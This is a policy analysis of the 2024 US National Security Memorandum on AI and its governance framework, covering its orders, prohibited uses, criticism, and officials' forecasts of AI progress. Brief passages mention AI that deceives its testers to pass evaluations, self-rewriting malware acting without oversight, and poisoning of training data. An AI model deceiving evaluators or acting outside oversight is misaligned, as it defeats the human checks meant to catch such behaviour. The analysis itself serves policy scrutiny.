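The reports would have reached few readers. The law professor Ashley Deeks noted in a collection of expert reactions at Just Security, a law and policy journal, that the memorandum did not require agencies to report anything to Congress.

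### Power, people and secrets

The orders in sections 3.1 and 3.2 aim to keep the American AI industry ahead, and some depend more than others on continued AI progress. One way to sort them is to imagine that frontier models had stopped improving the day after Biden signed the memorandum.

The push for more electricity depended most on AI continuing to grow. In the speech announcing the memorandum, Sullivan warned that the United States risked falling behind unless it added "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" of clean power within a few years. CSIS put the country's total generating capacity at 1,250 gigawatts, so an extra 300 would have been an increase of nearly a quarter. That much power would probably be needed only if models, or the number of people using them, kept growing quickly. The Institute for Law & AI also described the memorandum's energy provisions as preparation for expected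 future needs.

The order was much more modest than the speech. It directed the White House chief of staff to coordinate faster permits and incentives for data centers, power plants, transmission lines and data cables (3.1(e)(iv)). CSIS interpreted "coordinate" as a tacit admission that much of the authority belonged to Congress and to state and local governments. Faster permits for power lines would have been useful even without progress in AI. Janet Egan of CNAS noted that slow permits and scarce power in the United States had already encouraged companies to invest in data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

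If the big companies' approach to AI had stopped producing progress, large government computing facilities would have lost part of their value. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024) described the aim as developing the next generation of government supercomputers "with AI in mind". On that description, agencies would mostly have been adapting machines they wanted anyway, and scientists could have used them for other work. The memorandum also supported the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program that gives universities and other researchers access to computing power and data. Outside researchers with different ideas would have become more valuable if the companies' approach had stalled.

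Biden also made it a national security priority to let skilled foreign AI workers into the country, and told three departments to use "all available legal authorities" to bring them in quickly (3.1(c)(i)). These workers would have been useful whether the task was to extend the current paradigm or to find a new one. The emphasis on foreigners indicates some hurry. Constanza Vidal Bustamante of CNAS observed that training Americans takes a long time, and that the memorandum mentioned building a domestic AI workforce only briefly, without specific provisions.

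The memorandum gave the Director of National Intelligence 180 days to identify critical points in the AI supply chain and the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt them. This order did not require any forecast about AI, because chips are important to so much of the economy.

Bill Drexel of CNAS considered the threat of espionage especially acute for frontier models, which are expensive to build but easy to steal. If progress is fast, a stolen model soon becomes outdated, although it may be highly capable in the meantime, and if progress stops, the thief has caught up permanently. Security is therefore worthwhile in both cases. The White House announced that it was making foreign operations against the AI sector a top-tier intelligence priority, but the memorandum's public text orders only a 90-day review of intelligence priorities and recommendations for improving them (3.2(b)(i)).

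Biden's orders therefore carried fairly little risk if AI progress slowed. The most expensive projects, new power supplies and frontier-scale computing, depended most on continued progress, but the memorandum committed no new money to either.

### How far ahead the orders looked

The deadlines, which ranged from 30 to 540 days, mostly indicate how quickly officials thought agencies could work. The 540-day task was to produce guidance on computer-based biological and chemical research. It involved consulting several agencies and outside experts, and there is no reason to think Biden expected that danger to arrive later than the others. The order for the AI Safety Institute (AISI) to pursue tests of two models is also weak evidence about the pace of AI, because AISI already had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the government technology news site FedScoop.

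The orders in 3.3(e) and 3.3(f) use the phrase "current and near-future AI systems" at the start, then set deadlines of 120 to 270 days for tests and first reports. Given these deadlines, "near-future" probably meant the next generation or two of models, which would arrive within perhaps two years.

Other orders covered longer periods. The yearly progress reports had to continue for at least five years after the first ones, until about July 2030. The annual reports on safety tests and nuclear evaluations had no end date, and the Commerce Department had to establish an "enduring capability" for testing (3.3(c)). Withers contrasted this sustained approach with the many one-time reports in Biden's 2023 executive order. Briefing the president on frontier models every year would make little sense if officials thought the technology had peaked. But yearly reports are slow for such a fast-moving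 field, and would be a strange choice if officials were confident that AI would radically change the work of government within two or three years. The schedule best fits an expectation of steady, rapid progress over at least five years, though analysts disagree about whether the memorandum implied something more dramatic.

The longest commitments had no deadlines. The computing facilities and power lines that Biden wanted can remain in use for decades.

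## What kind of AI did the governance framework have in mind?

The memorandum's testing orders concerned what frontier models could do for anyone who used them. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* governed American security agencies' own use of AI, and it applied equally to a frontier model and a ten-year-old face recognition program. The twelve-page framework does not contain the words "frontier" or "general-purpose" and makes no prediction about AI progress. But its rules assume a fairly specific way of working with AI, in which a system produces an output and a trained person decides what to do with it.

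### Scope and structure

The framework has four "pillars". Pillar I lists prohibited and high-impact uses of AI, and Pillar II sets minimum safeguards for the high-impact ones. Under Pillar III, agencies inventory their high-impact uses each year, appoint a chief AI officer and set up a governance board. Pillar IV covers training and accountability.

The rules apply to new and existing AI that forms a component of a national security system, whether the agency built or bought it. Other federal AI came under the budget office's rules of March 2024, so in principle one set of rules or the other covered every use. But Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, complained in Just Security that the public did not know which programs fell under which rules. DFRLab's annotated *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also called the term "national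 security systems" too broad and predicted that agencies would apply it inconsistently.

A footnote in the framework excludes basic research, trials of a product an agency is considering buying, and work on general methods for measuring AI. Much of the AI Safety Institute's work on frontier models therefore probably fell outside the framework, which became relevant once an agency put a model to use.

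### The prohibited uses

Pillar I forbids agencies to use AI "with the intent or purpose" of doing nine things. Seven of the nine have a qualifier that leaves room for something similar:

| Prohibited purpose | Qualifier |
|---|---|
| Profiling, targeting or tracking people for exercising their rights | Applies only if "based solely on" that exercise |
| Suppressing free speech or the right to a lawyer | Applies only if unlawful |
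| Disadvantaging people because of race, sex, religion or similar traits | Applies only if unlawful |
| Detecting a person's emotional state | Allowed for "a lawful and justified reason" |
| Inferring religion, ethnicity, politics or similar traits from biometric data | Applies only if "relying solely on" such data |
| Estimating casualties and collateral damage before a strike | Allowed with rigorous testing and trained oversight |
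| Making the final decision on someone's immigration status | None |
| Issuing intelligence reports based solely on AI | Allowed with sufficient warning to the reader |
| Removing the human "in the loop" from presidential nuclear decisions | None |

The nuclear rule covers actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the rule beyond the launch itself to the warnings and assessments a president would rely on. AI can still help with those, for example by spotting missile launches in satellite data, as long as it does not replace the person responsible. The rule makes no exception for AI that outperforms people. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) treated the rule as a restatement of the administration's existing position. Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, renewed their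 commitment to the principle three weeks after the framework came out.

The framework allows AI casualty estimates on two conditions, although FedScoop's *AI national security memo aims to avoid U.S. 'squandering' its lead* listed such estimates among the prohibited uses. The agency must test the system rigorously within its "well-defined uses" and throughout its life, and the trained staff responsible for the estimates must oversee it. A program built to predict blast damage already has a well-defined use, but an agency using a general model would have to define one itself and test the model for it.

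### High-impact uses and their safeguards

A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that could create significant risks, such as risks to national security or to people's rights or safety. Pillar I lists seven kinds of activity in which a use is presumed high-impact if AI "controls or significantly influences" the outcome. They include labeling someone a suspected terrorist, tracking people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action, and handling nuclear materials that could accidentally be made into a weapon. A separate category covers decisions about federal employees, such as hiring and promotion.

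An intelligence agency that wants software to flag possible insider threats among its staff must first write down the purpose and expected benefit, and show that AI suits the job better than the alternatives. It must check the quality of the data behind the software, or get a description from the supplier if it cannot see the data. It must then test the software in realistic conditions and, where practicable, have someone who was not directly involved in building it evaluate it separately. The analysts who will use it need training in how it fails and in "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. The agency must keep monitoring the software after launch. If the benefits do not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, it must not use the software. Because this software affects employees, the agency must also offer a human review, where practicable, to anyone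 who disputes the result.

Agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to begin following these practices, which do not depend on how advanced the software is. The same requirements would apply to a frontier model and a much older statistical program if both flagged the same employees. Probably none would apply to the frontier model if it only summarized foreign newspapers.

This made the framework useful for AI that the memorandum neglected. Bill Drexel of CNAS wrote in Just Security that many of the most transformative defense uses of AI so far had little to do with frontier models. Sam Bresnick observed for CSET that the memorandum did not specify any military applications for state-of-the-art systems. The framework, by contrast, describes applications in some detail but hardly mentions types of model.

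### AI that acts without a person

The most forward-looking exception is the high-impact list's item on "malicious software", meaning cyberweapons that American agencies might operate themselves. It covers software designed to let AI "automatically and without human oversight" write or rewrite code in a way that risks unintended behavior, spread on its own, or damage or disrupt critical infrastructure. The newer idea here is a weapon that changes its own code after release, when its operators may no longer be able to see or stop it. Computer worms had already spread without human help for decades.

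The framework does not ban such software. An agency can deploy it after following the minimum safeguards, but some of these are hard to apply. One requires "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight" of AI-based actions, yet the item describes software that works without oversight. Perhaps a senior official could meet this requirement by approving the operation in advance. Testing is also difficult, because a program that rewrites itself soon differs from the version the agency tested. The drafters evidently thought this kind of autonomy plausible enough to regulate, though the text contains no estimate of when it might arrive. The item covers only malicious software, so a coding agent that rewrote an agency's logistics program unsupervised would be high-impact only if it met the general definition.

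A few other passages describe AI doing more than advising a person. The high-impact list includes AI as the "sole means" of producing and distributing finished intelligence analysis. Under Pillar III, departments are to consider guidelines for "automated determinations related to mission-critical decisions". The pillar also calls for good practice on "prompts", the instructions that people type into a language model. This is the clearest sign that the framework was written with such models in mind. The framework does not mention AI agents by name.

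Subsection 4.2(c) of the memorandum (White House, 2024) lists nine risks that agencies had to manage, and these too mostly concern faulty systems and careless or hostile people. The risks include discrimination, poor performance, and operators who do not understand a system's limits. The introduction to the list refers to AI outputs that "decide, or execute" an agency's actions, so the memorandum did not rule out delegation to AI. But the list does not include the risk that a capable system pursues a goal nobody gave it.

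The framework's largest omission is autonomous weapons, which it deliberately leaves to Defense Department Directive 3000.09. Breaking Defense's *How new White House AI memo impacts, and restricts, the Pentagon* (2024) explained that the department had revised this directive in 2023 to restrict such weapons without prohibiting them, and that some already existed, such as computer-controlled missile defenses. The framework emphasizes human decisions partly because the military systems most likely to act alone had their own rules. NSPM-11, which ended the framework as part of the memorandum's "associated guidance", gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The White House also ordered annual reviews of the directive to account for AI's "rapidly evolving capabilities".

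### How the rules were meant to keep up

Subsection 4.2(d) of the memorandum says that the government's AI rules "must keep pace with evolving technology". The main way to do this was periodic review by the National Security Council's Deputies Committee. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and former White House official, praised this arrangement in Just Security. But neither the memorandum nor the framework sets an interval for the reviews or names an event, such as a new capability, that would trigger one.

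Departments could move faster on their own. Their heads had to add prohibited or high-impact categories "as needed" and publish the additions, although part of the list could be classified. They also had to review their own guidance every year. The text gives them no power to remove anything from the common lists, so these changes could only make the rules stricter.

The framework also let a chief AI officer waive one or more safeguards for a specific system for up to a year, and then renew the waiver. The officer had to determine in writing that the safeguard would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", or would do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer could not delegate this power and had to inform the department head and the national security adviser within three days. Liang noted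 that prohibited uses were not eligible for waivers.

The critical operations ground is broad, and it could matter more as AI improves. If an agency comes to depend on a system for urgent work, almost any pause for testing will impede its operations.

### Criticism and the officials' replies

Civil liberties groups mostly objected that agencies would supervise themselves. Miller (2024), in *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy groups*, reported this complaint from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Patrick Toomey of the ACLU pointed out in Just Security that neither the memorandum nor the framework mentions the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an existing watchdog for counterterrorism programs. Toomey also found no provision for notifying or compensating members of the public harmed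 by an AI system. The framework provides for notice and appeals only for federal personnel.

Patel doubted that internal offices could prevent abuses, because those at the Department of Homeland Security had repeatedly failed to stop religious profiling and other abuses. Both Patel and Toomey considered the bans too narrow. An agency that wants to track a protester can usually name some reason besides the protest, and then the tracking is no longer based "solely" on protected speech.

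Two former National Security Council officials criticized the waivers. Brianna Rosen objected to letting intelligence agencies both run the waiver process and evaluate their own work. Ashley Deeks wanted an interagency group to review high-impact operations, with a high bar for waiving that review. The framework requires departments to publish the number of waivers each year, but FedScoop noted that they did not have to publish their inventories of high-impact uses.

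The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, made a more technical criticism in the week of the release. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) argued that commercial general-purpose models were too unreliable and insecure for military use. Attackers can plant false material in the web pages used for training, or extract personal data from a finished model by questioning it. In simulations, off-the-shelf models often made choices that escalated a conflict. The paper recommended considering whether to keep military AI separate from commercial models altogether. It also argued that the policy debate had focused on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and overlooked surveillance and targeting. This last criticism applies better to the memorandum's testing orders than to the framework, which regulates several surveillance uses directly.

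Patrick Tucker of Defense One (2024), which also covered the paper, raised it on the White House press call the day before the release. The officials replied that agencies had to accredit any national security system as fit for its purpose, that they were starting with pilots and experiments, and that they had designed the framework to be "continuously updated". These are reasonable answers about reliability. They also cited the memorandum's classified testing, which is less relevant because that testing mainly examined whether a model could help someone build a weapon or hack a network. On personal data, one official pointed to Biden's order restricting sales of Americans' data to adversaries. Khlaaf and colleagues had already noted that the order's restrictions did not extend to AI models trained on such data.

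Nobody on the call, including the officials, raised independent oversight. They generally defended the framework by arguing that clear prohibitions would speed up adoption, since agencies unsure of what the law allowed tended to avoid experimenting. Michael Horowitz, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post, told Breaking Defense that the department had decades of experience developing AI and writing policies for its safe use. That supports the claim that agencies could write competent rules, but it does not address the ACLU's concern about who would check that they followed them.

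### Did the design depend on a forecast?

The framework did not depend on a prediction about how fast AI would improve. Agencies would still have needed rules for watchlists and casualty estimates if models had stopped improving in October 2024. With rapid improvement, agencies would probably use models for more decisions, and the definition of high-impact use would cover the risky ones without an amendment.

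There is also an engineering case for judging AI by its use. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argued that general capability tests cannot show that a model is safe for a particular military job. They compared this to aviation, where regulators certify a specific aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. They also wanted explicit limits on risk. In one established scale, a safety system at the lowest level may fail up to 10% of the times it is needed, and one at the highest level no more than 0.01%. The framework asks for sufficient testing but sets no figure, so two agencies could accept very different error rates for the same use.

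The framework assumes that people can supervise AI effectively, which becomes harder as systems do more. Suppose an analyst needs ten minutes to check each person the insider-threat software flags. One analyst can check 48 people in an eight-hour day, so if the software flags 2,000 a day, the agency needs 42 analysts or much quicker checks. The framework requires "appropriate" oversight but does not specify how thorough it must be.

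Agencies also had to review "each existing or planned use" of AI, which works only for uses that someone knows about. An AI agent with a broad goal chooses its own steps, so an assistant tidying personnel files might label an employee a security risk. The required tests check whether a system performs as intended, but a system capable of deceiving its testers could appear to do so. The memorandum's definition of a dual-use model covers this kind of deception, but the framework has no safeguard that specifically requires agencies to look for it.

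## How did officials explain the memorandum's expectations?

Officials said more about the future of AI when they presented the memorandum than they had put in its public text. Between 23 October and 9 December 2024, they described its premises on a press call, in two written statements, in a speech and at a think-tank event. The speech, by the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, is the most useful because he described the range of forecasts he had heard and how the government should respond to it. Sullivan and Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser for AI, returned to the subject after they left office and spoke much more freely about very powerful AI.

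### Three versions of the premise

Two senior officials briefed reporters on condition of anonymity the day before the memorandum's release. According to the White House transcript, one of them described the premise behind the administration's whole approach to AI. The White House included a "fundamental premise" in its 24 October fact sheet on the memorandum. The same day, it published a statement by Lael Brainard, the director of the National Economic Council, that included a shorter version.

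| Statement | What matters | Its expected effect | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press call | Capabilities from "the transformer and large language model revolution" | "poised to shape" geopolitical, military and intelligence competition | No date, though "poised" suggests soon |
| Fact sheet | "advances at the frontier of AI" | "significant implications" for national security and foreign policy | "in the near future" |
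| Brainard | AI in general | "significant implications" for national security | No date |

The press-call description of frontier AI is the narrowest about technology. Unlike the memorandum, it ties frontier AI to the transformer, so it would be out of date if another network design replaced it.

Of the three, only the fact sheet gives a time for the premise, and its "will" is stronger than the "may" of subsection 1(e). But its claim is also easier to satisfy, because "in the near future" refers to the implications of AI and not to any particular ability. The sentence would be true if models became vastly more capable by 2027, or if they barely improved and foreign armies learned to use the ones they already had.

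Brainard's sentence left out both the frontier and the near future, probably for brevity rather than because she disagreed, since she went on to say that leadership in the most advanced models would be vital "in coming years". She was more specific about demand. She listed rapid growth in computing power for the "training and operation" of frontier models among the most pressing needs, and expected fast construction of AI infrastructure over the next several years.

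Brainard's reference to "operation" means that her expectation about infrastructure depended less on AI progress than it might seem. Companies need chips and electricity to run models for customers as well as to train them, so demand for data centers can keep growing for years after the models stop improving.

On the press call, the officials' main fear was "strategic surprise" by a rival such as China, which they expected if American agencies failed to adopt technology that American companies had already built. They did not cite a sudden leap in AI as a cause. They also wanted agencies to experiment to find out which systems suited which missions, so they evidently did not know this yet. None of these views required a firm opinion about the models of 2030.

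### Sullivan on speed

Sullivan announced the memorandum on 24 October at the National Defense University in Washington, before an audience of military officers and other security officials. He said AI differed from earlier technologies such as electricity, nuclear weapons and the internet in the speed of its development, the uncertainty about its future path and the leading role of private companies.

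Sullivan used protein folding to illustrate the speed of AI progress. A protein is a long chain of molecules that folds into a shape, which largely determines which other molecules it can interact with. Medical researchers study these shapes because many drugs work by attaching to a protein. Determining one shape in a laboratory, with X-rays or advanced microscopes, could take years. Sullivan said scientists had worked out about 150,000 structures by 2018. Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory, then showed that a computer could predict a structure without laboratory work, and by 2022 it had released predictions for almost every known protein, hundreds of millions of them. The number of available structures had grown more than a thousandfold in four years. The work had won a Nobel Prize a few weeks before the speech.

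Sullivan asked the audience to imagine the same pace of change in fields such as nuclear physics, rocketry and stealth.

The example fits the memorandum rather badly. DeepMind's system does one job, so it is not a frontier model by the memorandum's definition. Protein folding was also unusually well suited to AI, because it has a definite right answer and decades of laboratory work had produced a large public collection of solved cases for the system to learn from. Stealth technology has nothing comparable, and much of the relevant data is secret. The episode does show that a field can jump ahead suddenly after a long period of slow manual work. That is a good reason for a security official to worry about surprise, but it is weak evidence about how quickly general-purpose models would improve.

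Sullivan said that a specific AI application could look "fundamentally different six weeks from now". The memorandum says only that the frontier is "moving quickly" (1(h)). Almost any government purchase takes longer than six weeks, so if Sullivan's figure is taken literally, an agency that followed its normal procedures would receive a tool that was already out of date. He therefore wanted agencies to start using the most advanced systems just after companies developed them. He also said that new versions were appearing every few months, which is a more realistic interval for the models themselves.

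### Sullivan on the range of forecasts

Sullivan said in the speech that there was "huge uncertainty around AI's growth trajectory". Over four years he had talked to scientists, entrepreneurs, heads of AI laboratories, cloud computing companies and civil society groups. They agreed that AI was having a profound effect on the world but gave him different answers about what to expect next.

Experts at one end of the spectrum thought the AI revolution had barely begun. They expected capabilities to keep growing exponentially, "building on themselves to unlock paths we didn't know existed", and thought this could happen "well within this decade". Sullivan said that if they were right, few technological changes in history would compare.

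Experts at the other end thought that AI had reached a plateau or soon would, or at least that progress would slow considerably. They still took AI seriously, but thought the work that would matter for the foreseeable future was applying existing capabilities, which Sullivan called the "last-mile work".

Sullivan went well beyond subsection 1(e). The memorandum's forecast that AI "may continue" to improve covers the whole range between the two positions he described, but it doesn't describe either end. He also gave a rough date for the faster one. "Well within this decade" meant roughly five years at most, about as long as the memorandum required yearly progress reports to continue. The phrase about capabilities building on themselves also comes close to the idea of AI that speeds up its own development, which the memorandum doesn't include in its list of drivers.

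He attributed both positions to unnamed experts and did not say which group he believed or how likely either was to be right. He called AI "potentially transformative" but did not use the terms "AGI" or "superintelligence" in the speech.

Sullivan concluded that the government had to be ready for "every scenario along the spectrum", and for wherever AI was heading "in 2025, 2027, 2030, and beyond". He considered the degree of uncertainty unprecedented, and said it distinguished AI from many other technologies that governments had made policy about. He said that AI was already affecting logistics, the detection of software flaws and intelligence analysis, and that changes in how the military trained and fought were on the horizon. Nobody, he said, could predict what form other changes would take or how fast they would come.

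Whether the government can be ready for every pace of AI progress depends on the policy. Faster adoption makes sense whether AI has reached a plateau or is improving exponentially. If it has reached a plateau, the remaining gains come from using it well, as Sullivan's second group of experts recommended. If it is improving exponentially, an agency that can install a new model in a month will cope much better than one that needs three years. Rules that officials can revise also make sense in both cases. Sullivan linked the governance framework's regular updates to this uncertainty, because new capabilities or legal problems might appear that nobody had thought of.

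New power plants are a harder case. Sullivan introduced his warning about "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" with the words "One thing is for certain". On the plateau view, it was not certain unless demand for existing models was going to grow enormously. He may have expected such growth, as Brainard's statement suggests. He may also have thought that a power shortage during rapid progress would be much worse than a surplus during a slowdown, which would justify building even if rapid progress was fairly unlikely. But he made neither argument in the speech, and on electricity, at least, he was planning for growth rather than for the whole spectrum.

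### Why private leadership made forecasting harder

Sullivan said the role of private companies made the uncertainty harder to manage. When a government funds and directs work on a technology, its officials know roughly what is coming. But as national security adviser, Sullivan had to learn about the state of the art in frontier AI by asking the people building it, many of whom had a commercial interest in the answer.

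Sullivan credited private companies with giving the United States a lead in AI and sparing taxpayers training costs that could be "staggeringly high". But he said this lead would not help national security until agencies used the technology, and he compared the situation to a sports team that loses because its best players never take the field. He also said general-purpose systems cost much more to train and run than the narrow tools they were replacing, which was why the memorandum called for agencies to share computing resources.

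Buchanan developed the argument on 9 December 2024 in an interview at the think tank CSIS, which published the transcript as *U.S. Priorities for Domestic and International AI Governance* (2024). Trump had won the election by then, and Buchanan had 42 days left in office. He said the Defense Department, with some help from the intelligence agencies, had funded work on nuclear technology, space, radar, the early internet and the early microprocessor. Funding this work had enabled officials to understand the technology and shape it, but they were much less able to do either with frontier AI. Buchanan said the government had "very little control over what companies put out", although he thought private leadership was good overall.

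The officials who drafted subsection 1(e) were predicting the results of research they did not direct and could only partly see, which helps to explain the forecast's cautious wording.

### Buchanan and the question of AGI

Gregory Allen, who directed the AI center at CSIS, interviewed Buchanan there. Allen described the memorandum as "wrestling openly with what might come of things like AGI" and asked what Buchanan had been trying to accomplish with it. Allen's description was generous, since the memorandum's public text does not contain the term "AGI".

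Buchanan answered at length but avoided the subject of AGI. He described, "without getting into the AGI discussion", a shift toward general-purpose systems that could do more than one discrete task. A little later he said such systems had tremendous value for national security "even if they're not general intelligence".

There are two plausible explanations for this. One is that Buchanan was being discreet, since a White House official who predicted AGI in public would have made headlines, and he had good reason to avoid that in the middle of a transition. The other is that his argument did not need AGI, because it already applied to the models of 2024. He was worried about colleagues at the Pentagon who would say, correctly, that they had been doing AI for decades. They mostly meant supervised learning, in which developers train a model for one task on examples that people have labeled,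 such as photographs marked "tank" or "no tank". Buchanan replied that this was good but no longer enough, because the new systems were useful for many tasks and somebody outside the government had built them.

The CSIS transcript supports the second explanation, while Buchanan's remarks three months later make the first more likely than it seemed at the time. Both explanations may well be right.

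Buchanan also said he was quoting the memorandum directly when he described a paradigm shift "within AI" and not just a shift "to AI". The actual wording is "a paradigm shift within the AI field" (1(d)), so his version is a fair paraphrase. It shows more clearly that the sentence was meant for officials who thought their agencies had already adopted AI, and who were supposed to realize that they had adopted the previous kind.

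Buchanan described the inputs to AI progress more confidently than the memorandum did. He said that the current paradigm required large amounts of capital, chips, data and electricity, and that he was not really worried about the first three, at least for the United States. Allen mentioned that four of the largest American companies planned to spend $300 billion on data centers and energy for AI in 2025, almost half the defense budget. Buchanan saw electricity as the problem because American power demand had not risen sharply for about 25 years, so the country was out of practice at building new supply.

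Buchanan was answering a question about competitiveness. With enough money, chips and data, American companies can keep building larger systems, but he did not address whether those systems will be much better.

Allen then asked whether officials already had frontier AI in mind in October 2022, when they restricted chip exports to China. Buchanan would not speak for his colleagues, but said the military reasons the government gave at the time were sufficient. He said he had personally been convinced of the importance of computing power since before he joined the government, so at least for him, the memorandum's emphasis on compute was not a reaction to ChatGPT.

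### Buchanan after leaving office

In March 2025, about two months after he left the White House, Buchanan gave an interview to the journalist Ezra Klein. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, an article prompted by the interview, reported that he thought transformative AI was likely to arrive before the end of the decade. Marketing AI Institute's *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming (And We're Not Ready)*, a less careful summary from a trade blog, said he expected AGI within a few years, probably during Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.

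These forecasts are of different things, but each is far more definite than anything Buchanan said publicly about the memorandum while in office. He was close to the fast end of Sullivan's spectrum.

The memorandum does not necessarily reflect this forecast. Buchanan was one adviser, and the memorandum was a presidential order produced through a long process across many agencies. He may also have become more confident in the months after the signing. But he was working on AI policy at the White House until shortly before the interview, so the fact that the memorandum does not mention AGI cannot mean that nobody there took the idea seriously.

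According to the trade blog, Buchanan also said the government was actively preparing for AGI. The public text contains no order to prepare for AGI, but some of its orders would help with that, such as the tests for autonomous behavior and for AI that develops other AI.

Buchanan looked back at greater length in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025. He said several hypotheses he had held in 2021, but could not then prove, had "come true", mainly that AI would matter greatly for national security and that computing power was central to its development. He traced the second to research on *scaling laws*, the finding that language models improve predictably as developers use more compute. A 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic had expressed this finding mathematically. Buchanan thought the laws had held for the five years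 since and that AI progress was, if anything, accelerating.

This is probably the best explanation of why the memorandum is much firmer about compute than about capabilities. Someone who trusts the scaling laws can be confident that more compute will produce better models without knowing what those models will be able to do. But this account comes from a man recalling his own foresight, and he disclosed in the interview that he advises Anthropic and other AI companies. The hypotheses he claimed were confirmed are also relatively modest and do not include a date for AGI.

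He likewise defended the chip restrictions as sound policy "independent of AGI considerations". The same reasoning applies to many of the memorandum's orders.

Buchanan told ChinaTalk he agreed that AI should change how intelligence agencies organize their work, not merely give them better tools. The administration had raised this question, he said, but had produced only "the very beginnings of gestures of an answer", partly because "the tech wasn't there" in 2023 and 2024. His account fits the governance framework's reliance on human decisions. The drafters wrote for the software they knew, even though at least one of their colleagues expected much more capable software within a few years.

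Officials also did not know the technology especially well from daily use. Buchanan recalled that for almost all of his time at the White House, AI tools of this kind were unavailable on government computers, even on unclassified networks. He measured success by how soon agencies could use a new model after a company released it, including on classified systems. He compared the danger of strategic surprise, which officials had described on the press call a year earlier, to the history of the tank. The British and French invented it in the First World War, and the Germans used it to overrun much of Europe in the Second.

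### Sullivan after leaving office

In the summer of 2025, while the memorandum was still in force, Sullivan gave his own view of the timeline in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*. He said that people had to take very seriously the possibility of transformative AI "in the next couple of years", as he had when he was national security adviser, and that policy had to treat it as "a distinct possibility". But he did not think it was inevitable, or certain to arrive by 2027, 2028 or even 2030, because very capable people disagreed about how many obstacles remained.

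In 2025 Sullivan described the same spectrum as in the speech, but made his own place on it clearer. In October 2024 he had reported that some experts expected rapid, self-reinforcing progress. In 2025 he said that he had used that possibility as a planning assumption while in office. This is a recollection that the public documents neither confirm nor contradict, though it is consistent with his insistence in the speech on preparing for 2027 as well as 2030.

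When he summarized the memorandum for the podcast, Sullivan said it told agencies that America led at the frontier but was "behind the curve" in applying AI to national security, and had to move faster. He did not mention a forecast. He also admitted that he had trouble with abstractions such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better versions of themselves. He preferred to work on concrete problems in security, the economy and society, and found the existential questions "too imponderable at the moment", although he stressed that he took them seriously. He argued that solving the nearer problems would prepare the government for the larger ones.

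Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, replied that this seemed to depend on having enough time. Sullivan answered that concrete work would still be the best preparation if the extreme scenario arrived in 2027. His argument is reasonable for hacking or biological weapons, where the tests and defenses that agencies need now would also help against a stronger model. It is less convincing for controlling AI systems, because a government could become very good at stopping human criminals from misusing AI without learning how to stop a system that nobody was directing.

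By January 2026 Sullivan had turned the spectrum into a planning method. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that most confident advice on AI rests on hidden assumptions about the future. Their article, which first appeared in the journal *Foreign Affairs* and which the website Kritik Bakis republished in full, asks three questions:

- Will AI progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI that far outpaces people and can improve itself, or will it remain "bounded and jagged", with impressive results in some areas and persistent weaknesses in others?
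- Will rivals find it easy or hard to copy a breakthrough?
- Is China racing to the frontier, or planning to imitate what others build?

Three questions with two answers each make eight possible worlds. Sullivan and Feldman recommended that officials choose the world they consider most likely and test every major policy against it. Officials should then check how the policy would perform in the worst of the other worlds, and whether they could reverse it if they were wrong. Intelligence agencies should watch for signs of movement from one world to another and update the odds of each. Sullivan and Feldman did not say which world they considered most likely.

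Their second question addresses an assumption that Sullivan did not examine in his 2024 speech. He considered only how fast AI would progress, but the value of a lead also depends on how long it lasts. If copying is easy, being first brings a brief advantage, and export controls and secrecy are worth less. The memorandum's policy of staying ahead in frontier models makes the most sense if progress is fast and copying is hard. Sullivan and Feldman still judged that computing power, and the energy to run it, would remain the foundation of AI capability in most of their worlds, which gives some support to Sullivan's earlier certainty about electricity.

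They also wanted the government to have a separate plan ready for each of the eight worlds. The public text of the memorandum instead gives agencies a single list of tasks for every future. It includes no most likely case and no signs of faster or slower progress that would lead officials to change the list.

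## Did the memorandum imply that transformative AI was near?

The memorandum's public text neither implied that transformative AI was near nor ruled it out. Biden expected AI to keep improving and wanted agencies to use it quickly, but he signed no public text predicting that AI would soon change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The memorandum can still reasonably be read as assuming large gains within a few years, as carefully avoiding a forecast, or as being mostly about getting agencies to use existing AI.

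### The case that it expected large gains soon

The memorandum said that the forces behind recent AI progress "show little sign of abating", which naturally suggests that progress would continue to be very fast. Biden also told the government to "urgently consider" how AI could affect its mission. He ordered tests of whether models could behave maliciously on their own or develop other dangerous models, and a chatbot that only summarizes reports would not need such tests.

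In his CNAS commentary, Caleb Withers came close to saying that the memorandum implied transformative AI was near. He praised it for recognizing the need to prepare for dramatic advances "even in areas where current models have so far proved underwhelming". Preparing for advances in those areas meant looking beyond how AI performed in October 2024.

Aram Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University who attended Sullivan's speech, found similar ambition in the orders to agencies. In *Aram Gavoor on the Biden Administration's AI National Security Memo* (Frazier, Gavoor and Patja, 2024), an episode of the Lawfare podcast, he called the budget office's earlier rules for civilian agencies "tepid" about generative AI, whereas the memorandum told security agencies to "reach for the stars". He illustrated the change with an example from the speech, a guided missile whose hardware might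 stay the same for years while its software changed every month. A military that plans for monthly updates seems to expect the software to keep getting better, but Gavoor also mentioned the need to keep up with an enemy's electronic warfare, which would require frequent updates even if AI had stopped improving.

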